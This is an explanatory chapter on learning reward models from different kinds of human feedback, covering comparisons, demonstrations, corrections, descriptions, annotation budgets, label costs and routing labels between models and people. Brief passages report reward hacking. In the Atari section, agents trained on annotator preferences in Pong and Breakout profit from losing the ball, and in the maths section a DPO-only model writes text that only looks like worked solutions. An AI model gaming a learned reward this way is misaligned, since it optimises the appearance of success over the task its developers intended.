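It is hard to compare kinds of feedback fairly on language models because their answers have no known true score. In a simulated control task, such as making a virtual ant walk, a program scores every movement. Researchers can derive any kind of feedback from that score, train a reward model on each kind, and compare how well agents learn from those models.

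### One formula for every kind of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of feedback fit one formula. They treat whatever a person does as a choice $c^*$ from a set of options $\mathcal C$. A function $\psi$ turns each option into a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions that corresponds to a response from a language model. The higher the reward of an option, the more likely the person is to choose it:

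$$P(c^*\mid r,\mathcal C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well, and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. At zero the person chooses at random, and at very high values they almost always pick the best option. With two options and $\beta=1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose a robot can cross a room by four routes. It loses 1 point for each minute it takes and 3 points for each rug tile it steps on.

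| Route | Minutes | Rug tiles | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | −7 |
| C | 3 | 2 | −9 |
| D | 12 | 0 | −12 |

In a comparison, the person sees two routes and picks one. In a correction, the robot sets off along B and the person can push it onto A or C, or leave it alone. In a demonstration, the person steers the robot, so all four routes are options even though nobody lists them. The formula gives the chance that the person chooses A, the best route:

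| Feedback | Options | Careful person (β = 1) | Careless person (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A, B | 73% | 55% |
| Correction | A, B, C | 71% | 42% |
| Demonstration | A, B, C, D | 70% | 37% |

The robot applies the formula in reverse to infer the reward from a person's choice. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities that the penalty for a rug tile is 1 or 3. If a careful person prefers A to B, the probability that the penalty is 3 rises to 73%. If they demonstrate A, it rises to 82%, because they also passed over C.

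The inference goes wrong if the robot is mistaken about which options the person considered. If someone demonstrates B because they didn't notice A, the robot will infer that crossing the rug is less bad than it is.

Jeon and colleagues also sketch a kind of feedback close to span marking, in which a person picks the best stretch of a trajectory from all stretches of the same length. They interpret a thumbs down to mean that the robot did worse than the person expected. This supports the earlier caution about the theorems on thumbs up and thumbs down, which assume a fixed standard.

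### Six types from one hidden reward

The formula doesn't show which kind of feedback trains the best agent. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds on ten tasks. In six tasks the agent moved a virtual body, in one it controlled a robot arm, and in three it drove a car. The feedback came from a simulated teacher, which used the true reward or expert agents trained on it.

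| Feedback | What the simulated teacher supplied | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a segment | Squared error |
| Comparison | The better of two segments | Pairwise |
| Demonstration | An expert's segment, preferred to random behaviour | Pairwise |
| Correction | An expert's segment, preferred to the original from the same starting point | Pairwise |
| Description | The average reward of a group of similar moments | Squared error |
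| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups | Pairwise |

A segment is a stretch of up to 50 steps. Each dataset had either 10,000 segments, taken from agents at different stages of training, or 10,000 groups of moments. For ratings, the reward model was trained so that its predicted rewards for the steps in a segment added up to the segment's score. The pairwise loss is the one InstructGPT used, applied to the summed rewards of two segments. Once a reward model was trained, a new agent learned from its rewards alone.

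Demonstrations and corrections used the same expert segments and differed only in the behaviour those segments were paired with. Metz and colleagues found that random behaviour worked better than other imperfect behaviour. This result may not hold for text, where random words would be too easy to tell from a good answer.

### Perfect, noisy and combined feedback

With perfect feedback, no type was best on every task. Descriptions and descriptive preferences usually produced the best agents, but demonstrations did best on the swimmer task. On three tasks, some types of feedback produced agents as good as the experts, but on others, including the ant and swimmer tasks, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

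Descriptions had a large advantage in this test. Each description gives the reward model the average true reward of a few similar moments, so 10,000 of them come close to a table of the reward function. A comparison only shows which of two segments, together up to 100 steps long, has the higher total reward. A person who could supply such accurate numbers for descriptions could probably write the reward function.

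Performance also dropped more with descriptions and ratings when the researchers reduced the number of labels, while comparisons still worked fairly well. The test was somewhat unfair to descriptions, because the researchers formed the groups from the full dataset, and forming fewer groups from the start would have made each one broader.

How closely a reward model matched the true reward poorly predicted how well the agent performed. Models trained on demonstrations and corrections matched the true reward least, yet demonstrations produced a nearly expert agent on the humanoid task. On the ant task, some reward models matched the true reward closely but produced weak agents.

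Metz and colleagues then added random noise to the feedback. The noise weakened the match between learned and true reward most for ratings and comparisons, and less for descriptions. The agents often still learned well. Moderate noise even improved some of them, especially those trained with corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from relying too much on nearly identical pairs.

The same noise setting isn't equally severe for every type of feedback. For comparisons, the noise reversed labels mostly when the two segments had similar rewards. For demonstrations, it distorted the recorded states and actions of an expert who had performed well. The researchers didn't simulate how a person who makes a mistake while demonstrating has to continue from the situation it creates.

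The researchers combined the six types of feedback by putting the reward models' outputs on a common scale and then either averaging them or giving more weight to the models whose predictions were more certain. On the cheetah task, the combination matched the best single type. On one of the walking tasks, it did no better than the single types did on average. In an earlier trial on the cheetah task, corrections were the weakest type, and every pair that excluded them did better than either of its two types alone. Choosing which types to combine may therefore work better than using all six.

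### What simulation leaves out

The experiment used about the same number of labels for each type of feedback, regardless of how much effort a person would need to produce them. Choosing between two clips takes seconds, while few people could steer a simulated ant's joints through 50 steps. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-Blender*, note that people may be unable to demonstrate some continuous control tasks.

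Descriptions may be more practical than they seem. *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) presents a display that lets a person label whole groups of states at once. On simple movement tasks, group labelling produced much better agents than individual comparisons did for the same labelling time.

The simulation also leaves out the errors people tend to make with each kind of feedback. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to behaviour with similar true rewards, which a simulated teacher would rate alike. Agents trained on these people's ratings still did almost as well as agents trained on simulated ratings. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most labellers preferred the lower-scoring segment in some comparisons because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy,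 and random noise doesn't reproduce a shared preference like this. Metz and colleagues also dropped comparisons between segments with nearly equal rewards, which people would probably find hardest.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, argue that researchers should measure $\beta$ separately for each kind of feedback. They give a person a known reward to aim for, collect feedback, and find the $\beta$ that best explains it. In their simulations, setting $\beta$ too high did more harm than setting it too low, because too high a $\beta$ made the robot treat mistakes as deliberate choices. Fitting $\beta$ also improved learning from real people.

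They also found that the most informative kind of feedback depends on how reliable the person is. Demonstrations gave more information than comparisons when $\beta$ was high and less when it was low, even when both had the same $\beta$. The route example suggests a reason, since the careless person chose the best route in 55% of comparisons but only 37% of demonstrations. Those demonstrations had four options, and a real one has far more.

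### Which labels rule out the most reward functions

If people never made mistakes, each answer would rule out some possible rewards for certain. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, ask which kind of feedback would rule out the most if a teacher could give an unlimited amount of it. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes and rug tiles. Preferring trajectory $\xi^+$ to $\xi^-$ then limits the weights $w$ to those for which

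$$w^\top\big(\Phi(\xi^+)-\Phi(\xi^-)\big)\ge 0$$

where $\Phi$ adds up each feature along a trajectory, counting later steps for less. Under their assumptions, they prove that all possible comparisons leave a smaller set of weights than all possible demonstrations, and also a smaller set than all possible corrections.

In the room with the rug, suppose the robot knows that a minute costs 1 but doesn't know the cost of a tile.

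| Feedback | Possible cost of a tile |
|---|---|
| Demonstration of A | At least 2 |
| Comparison: C preferred to D | At most 4.5 |
| All six comparisons | 2 to 4.5 |

The demonstration shows that A beats each of the other routes, but not how those routes compare with one another, and repeating it adds no information. That doesn't matter in this room, because A is the best route if the penalty per rug tile is 2 or more. In a second room, where avoiding one tile takes five extra minutes, the robot should cross the rug if the penalty is 3 and go round if it is 10, so it needs the upper limit on the penalty to decide.

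The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the definitions. Larian and colleagues treat every demonstration or correction as one or more comparisons, so the set of all comparisons already includes them. To show that comparisons rule out strictly more, they assume that at least one comparison adds something new.

That assumption also excludes informative ties. If a tile cost exactly 2, routes A and B would be equally good, and a person who demonstrated both as best would reveal the exact cost. Comparisons that always had a clear winner would only narrow the cost to between 1.5 and 4.5.

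The result also requires that the teacher can compare any two trajectories, including ones with different starting points. Comparisons have an advantage over corrections because a corrected trajectory must start where the original did. With language models, annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, which is like comparing trajectories with the same starting point. When they do, unlimited corrections would reveal as much as unlimited comparisons under the paper's definitions.

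The theorem also doesn't account for the number of labels used. One demonstration of the best of 1,000 routes shows that it beats the other 999, whereas there are 499,500 possible comparisons between pairs of the 1,000 routes. In the paper's own simulations of a small grid world, with 1 to 20 labels, demonstrations always left the fewest rewards still possible, and comparisons came close only at 15 or more labels. These simulations counted a demonstration as one label however long it was. The propositions therefore don't establish which kind of label is worth more to a developer.

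The choice of comparisons also matters. In a grid world with lava, randomly chosen comparisons taught the robot less than emergency stops, because two random routes rarely differed in how much lava they touched. Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward uncertain. Feedback from another environment can help, and it needn't be a comparison. If a person demonstrated crossing the rug in the second room, the robot would learn that the penalty per tile is at most 5.

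### Demonstrations and comparisons together in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI ran an early test of combining demonstrations with preference comparisons in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They trained agents on nine video games without showing them the score. An expert game tester supplied three to nine demonstrations per game. The agent first learned to imitate them, then played the game while an annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips of its play. A reward model learned from the comparisons, the agent trained on the model's rewards, and the cycle repeated with new clips. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons.

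In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the hidden score. Adding these comparisons to imitation improved the results in every game except *Private Eye*. An agent trained by imitation alone plays most Atari games badly and can't do much better than the demonstrator.

Demonstrations mattered most in games where an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, comparisons alone produced no progress. An agent that never reaches anything valuable produces equally poor clips, so comparing them gives the reward model very little to learn from. The demonstrations helped the agent reach states where its clips began to differ in quality. A language model can usually write a plausible answer before it gets any feedback, so it may need this kind of help less often.

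Poor demonstrations could hurt performance. In the driving game *Enduro*, where the tester averaged 641 points, agents trained on the full set of comparisons reached about 1,600 points without demonstrations and 1,200 with them.

Ibarz and colleagues also paired the agent's early clips with clips from the demonstrations and automatically labeled the demonstrations as better. This helped in the three games that were hardest to explore, including *Private Eye*, but hurt in *Breakout*, where the tester had played badly.

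At the game's speed, the demonstrations lasted about 12 to 84 minutes per game, whereas 6,800 comparisons would take about nine hours at the study's rate of 750 an hour. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. These figures don't include the time the tester had spent learning to play.

Contractors made the comparisons in some runs, and 5% to 10% of their labels were mistakes. Agents trained on these labels did about as well as those trained on the program's labels in most games, but worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Some of the worse performance came from deliberate judgements rather than mistakes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the annotator penalised deaths, which the score didn't, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the annotator favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes benefit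 from losing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

Jeon and colleagues' simulations support using demonstrations first. When a program selected the most informative question at each stage, it selected demonstrations early and comparisons later, to refine the reward. But the simulated people in that test never made mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues warn against always using this order, since comparisons can be more informative from the start if people demonstrate badly.

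### Effort measured with people

Few studies have measured how much effort different kinds of feedback take. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) used the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, to compare 12 people who answered preference questions about a robot with 12 from an earlier study who had guided a robot by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for answering questions and 31.7 for guiding the robot. Overall workload was 17.4 for answering questions and 24.2 for guiding, but this difference could be due to chance, and it shrinks when physical demand is excluded. The clearest reduction in effort therefore came from not having to move the robot, and the comparison provides little evidence about the mental effort of writing an answer.

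Comparisons can also be more tiring than other kinds of feedback when there are many of them. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people watched videos of an assistive robot and gave their preferences in several ways. They used an average of 73 words to describe what they wanted, and found this less demanding than comparisons on every part of the same questionnaire. But the comparison method involved up to 153 questions, one for every pair of 18 options, with a 30-minute limit. If a person's preferences are consistent, an ordinary sorting procedure can rank 18 options with at most 59 comparisons, so choosing the questions better would have removed much of the burden.

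## Dividing a fixed budget between demonstrations and comparisons

A developer with a fixed annotation budget has to decide how to split it between demonstrations and comparisons. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied this choice with more than 1,000 training runs. They tested budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples, with demonstrations making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each budget. For example, with a budget of 10,000 and 25% demonstrations, they trained a model on 2,500 demonstrations with SFT and then on 7,500 comparisons with DPO.

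The main models were the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Each run trained and tested a model on a single task.

| Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Summaries from Reddit | People's choices between summaries | GPT-4o compares with a reference |
| Being helpful | Highest-rated HelpSteer responses | Highest-rated response paired with lowest-rated | GPT-4o compares with a reference |
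| Following precise instructions | Synthetic | Synthetic | IFEval, which a program can check |
| Primary-school maths | Solutions by GPT-4o | Model solutions scored by GPT-4o | Accuracy on GSM8K |

With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. Above that, the best share of comparisons grew with the budget. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. Earlier work suggests this is because gains from supervised fine-tuning follow a power law, so each further improvement takes many more demonstrations.

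That fourfold saving is relative to a poor division of the budget. On maths, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

### Why comparisons alone failed on mathematics

When Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO on a base model without first training it on demonstrations, maths scores barely improved, which they call the cold-start problem. The base model often answered in a word or a phrase, even when the prompt told it to work in steps. DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, so it discourages the large shift from short answers to step-by-step solutions.

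One test question asks for the price of a pair of boots that costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The table shows Llama's answers to this question after different kinds of training, and the average length of its answers to 50 test questions.

| Training | Answer to the boots question | Average length in characters |
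|---|---|---|
| None | $200, with no working | 289 |
| 10,000 comparisons | Numbered steps that repeat one line, with no answer | 568 |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps, but subtracts the $5 and gets $94 | 426 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | Clear steps and the right answer, $104 | 446 |

Comparisons alone taught the model to write text that looked like worked solutions, but not to solve the math problems. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations first fixed this and raised performance on GSM8K by 15% to 20%. Weakening DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model also helped, but only slightly.

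The way the researchers built the comparisons may be part of the cause. Both solutions in each maths pair came from a Llama model that had already been trained on 1,000 demonstrations, so both were probably written in steps. Because DPO learns from the difference between two responses, such pairs can teach a model which steps are better, but they contain little information about whether to write steps at all. The "comparisons only" runs also relied on 1,000 demonstrations that weren't counted in the budget.

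The problem was milder for summaries and instruction following. There, the larger models did eventually improve with comparisons alone, given enough of them.

### Prices and cost ratios

The main experiment measures the budget in number of examples, which assumes that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues then recalculated the results for maths and instruction following at several cost ratios, with a demonstration costing from ten times as much as a comparison (10:1) to a fifth as much (1:5). At most ratios, the best plan was still a small set of demonstrations followed by comparisons. Spending more on demonstrations was better only when the budget was small or a demonstration was much cheaper than a comparison.

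The study priced human labels at $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison, and concluded that the cost ratio of demonstrations to comparisons was between 2:1 and 1:1. Those prices give a range from 1.5:1 to 0.75:1. A bigger problem is that neither price is for the kind of work a developer would buy.

The demonstration price comes from *Dynabench* (2021), which gives the cost of examples in three datasets about logical relations between sentences. A worker on these datasets typically writes one sentence that follows from a given text, contradicts it or does neither, which is far less work than writing a full answer.

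*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated the comparison price by multiplying the 304 words in an average Reddit post and its two summaries by Google Cloud's list price for classification, about $0.11 per 50 words. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators or hiring experts, but it is still plausible for short texts. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that having three people label a pair cost ¥6.3, then about $0.88, or $0.29 per judgement.

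### What newer studies paid

Better evidence on how much writing costs relative to judging comes from studies in which similar people did both. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots in China, two law graduates, who were paid $15 an hour, each judged whether 800 short requests for legal advice were complete, taking a little over a minute per request. They also spent seven hours each writing 72 such requests. Writing a request therefore cost about ten times as much as judging one if they split the 72 between them, or five times as much if each wrote all 72.

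*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers much longer tasks from 44 occupations, such as legal documents and financial analyses. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to produce the finished work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. At median wages, that is $361 to produce and $86 to review, a ratio of 4.2:1. Real prices would probably be higher because these experts averaged 14 years of experience.

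Public prices for fine-grained labels are scarcer. The closest recent figure comes from *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), where annotators labelled opinions about particular aspects of a product or service. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives a price for the much simpler task of labelling whether a TikTok comment is hate speech.

| Label | Study | Price |
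|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech label, one person | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | $0.083 |
| Hate-speech label, GPT-5.2 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | $0.001 |
| Opinions by aspect, three people | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | £0.41 (about $0.55) |
| Opinions by aspect, GPT-5.2 Pro | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | About $0.36 |
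| Legal request, student writes it | *LexPilot* | $0.70 |
| Legal request, law graduate writes it | *LexPilot* | $1.46 to $2.92 |
| Legal request, law graduate judges it | *LexPilot* | $0.28 |
| Professional work, expert writes it | Patwardhan and colleagues | $361 |
| Professional work, expert reviews it | Patwardhan and colleagues | $86 |

The cost of labeling an example with a model depends heavily on which model is used and how many tokens it reads and writes. The $0.36 figure is based on 10,000 tokens per example, and a self-hosted model would do the same work for at most about $0.0025.

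### A budget for long expert answers

Suppose a developer has $500,000, the size of a small data contract, to train a model to write long professional documents. At the *GDPval* prices, the money buys 1,385 demonstrations, 5,813 comparisons or a mix of the two. The table shows how many of each it buys under three price assumptions, with one demonstration for every three comparisons, the ratio that did well in the training runs.

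| Situation | Demonstration | Comparison | $500,000 buys | Money spent on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert judges each pair | $361 | $86 | 807 demonstrations, 2,423 comparisons | 58% |
| Three experts judge each pair | $361 | $258 | 440 demonstrations, 1,321 comparisons | 32% |
| Experts have already written the documents | $20 | $86 | 1,798 demonstrations, 5,395 comparisons | 7% |

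The $20 is an invented allowance for collecting and cleaning a document that already exists. The other prices follow from the *GDPval* figures.

In the first situation, demonstrations are a quarter of the examples but take more than half of the money. Cutting them to a tenth of the examples would leave 440 demonstrations and raise the number of comparisons to 3,964. The repriced results support reducing the share of demonstrations, because the price ratio here, 4.2:1, is close to the 5:1 they covered. The right size of the cut is uncertain, since those results were for short maths solutions and instruction following.

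The second situation is realistic because experts often disagree. Experts in *GDPval* agreed on 71% of comparisons, and three graded each model output. Paying for three judgements lowers the ratio to 1.4:1, so there is less reason to cut demonstrations. In the third situation, demonstrations are cheaper than comparisons, as in the 1:5 test, and the developer should probably buy more of them. Splitting the budget equally would buy 12,500 demonstrations and 2,907 comparisons, if that many documents exist.

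A budget of $50,000 instead of $500,000, with demonstrations at $361 each, would buy at most about 580 examples, however it was divided. In training runs of that size, demonstrations did best, but only when they cost no more than comparisons.

Comparisons work best when the responses come from the current model or a closely related one, whereas demonstrations aren't tied to one model. Lambert also warns that teams often discard much of the first few weekly batches in a contract because of quality problems. If a third of the comparisons are unusable, the price of each usable one rises from $86 to $129.

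Demonstrations lose value as models improve. In 2025, experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in *GDPval*, as good as or better than an expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. A $361 demonstration that is no better than the model's own attempt is a poor training example, but an expert can still pick the better of two of the model's attempts.

A reviewer who has spent nearly two hours on a document could also mark the faulty spans. CH-Wang and colleagues found that marking spans added about 9% to the time needed for ranking, and that extra time would cost about $8 here. Spending the money on span marking might be better than buying more comparisons, but Raghavendra and colleagues didn't include span marking or any other fine-grained label.

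The study has other limits. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so computing costs were negligible next to labeling costs. The preference methods, DPO and the related KTO, used a fixed set of responses. A separate reward model could score new responses throughout training, which might make each comparison more useful. Much of the data was synthetic, and GPT-4o judged the responses on two of the four tasks. The runs started from base models, while many developers start from a model that already follows instructions and may need fewer demonstrations to avoid a cold start.

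### Sending only some comparisons to people

A developer can buy more comparisons for the same money by having a model make most of them. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated the price of a GPT-4 label at $0.06, less than a tenth of its estimate for a human label. In its summarisation experiment, which used labels from a different model, human raters liked summaries from a system trained on model labels as much as those from one trained on human labels. Training on both sets was no better than training on human labels alone. Human labels are therefore most worth buying for pairs the model would get wrong.

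Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, propose a way to find those pairs:

1. GPT-4o labels the pairs in a random part of the dataset.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs. It learns patterns that hold across many pairs, so a wrong label often conflicts with its scores.
3. A program sorts the pairs by how strongly the scores support GPT-4o's label. It reverses the labels that conflict most, and people label the next most doubtful group.
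4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, which count several times, and on GPT-4o's most reliable labels. The cycle then repeats.
5. The final reward model labels the whole dataset.

People labeled 6% of the pairs in a public dialogue dataset and 7% of those in a public summary dataset. The researchers then used DPO to train a language model on each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each trained model's output to the SFT model's.

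| Source of labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the pairs carefully made the human labels much more useful. Xu and colleagues think their method beat full human labelling because it filtered out noisy labels. But careful selection wasn't enough by itself. When they gave human labels no extra weight and kept doubtful model labels, the reward model's accuracy on dialogue after five rounds fell from 87.7% to 75.8%, about where it started.

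People labelled 6% of the pairs in the full dataset, but the method used only a quarter of the dataset, so they labelled about 24% of the pairs it used. A developer whose whole dataset was the size of that quarter would save about three quarters of the human labels, not 94%.

The cost of labelling also depends on the pairs. At $0.67 each, human labels for 100,000 pairs would cost $67,000. The targeted method would need 6,000 human labels and 25,000 model labels. At $0.06 per model label, the total would be about $5,500. But people may also be least consistent on the doubtful pairs. If each of these needed three annotators, the total would rise to about $13,600, a fifth of the cost of full human labelling. Using a model that costs $0.36 per label instead would raise the total by nearly as much.

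The experiment used human labels from existing datasets rather than collecting new ones. The final reward models reportedly matched a surprisingly high share of the test labels, 91.8% for dialogue and 89.6% for summaries. Reward models in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that trained on human labels from the same sources matched only 72% to 79%. The test labels may have been unusually clean, which would make the method look better than it would with ordinary annotators.

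In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels mainly to check and guide model labels. People verified a set of pairs using search engines and language models. The team then trained a reward model on model-labelled pairs and tested it on the verified set. For each mistake, a program retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled pairs, and language models labelled these using verified pairs as examples in the prompt. After eight rounds, automatic filtering extended the process to 26 million pairs without further human work. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the resulting data averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model listed in the paper, which had 70 billion parameters. The team reports that the human annotation contributed to the gain.

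Routing saves the most money where human labels are expensive. *CrowdAgent* (2025), a system that divides labelling between models and people, sends 5% of items to people. It budgets $0.015 for a simple human label and $1.50 for one that needs specialist knowledge. Over 100,000 items, this routing avoids about $1,400 of human labelling for simple labels and $142,500 for specialist ones.

Developers also have the most trouble checking a model's labels on specialist work. On the *GDPval* tasks, an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than experts agreed with one another. But Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for expert graders.
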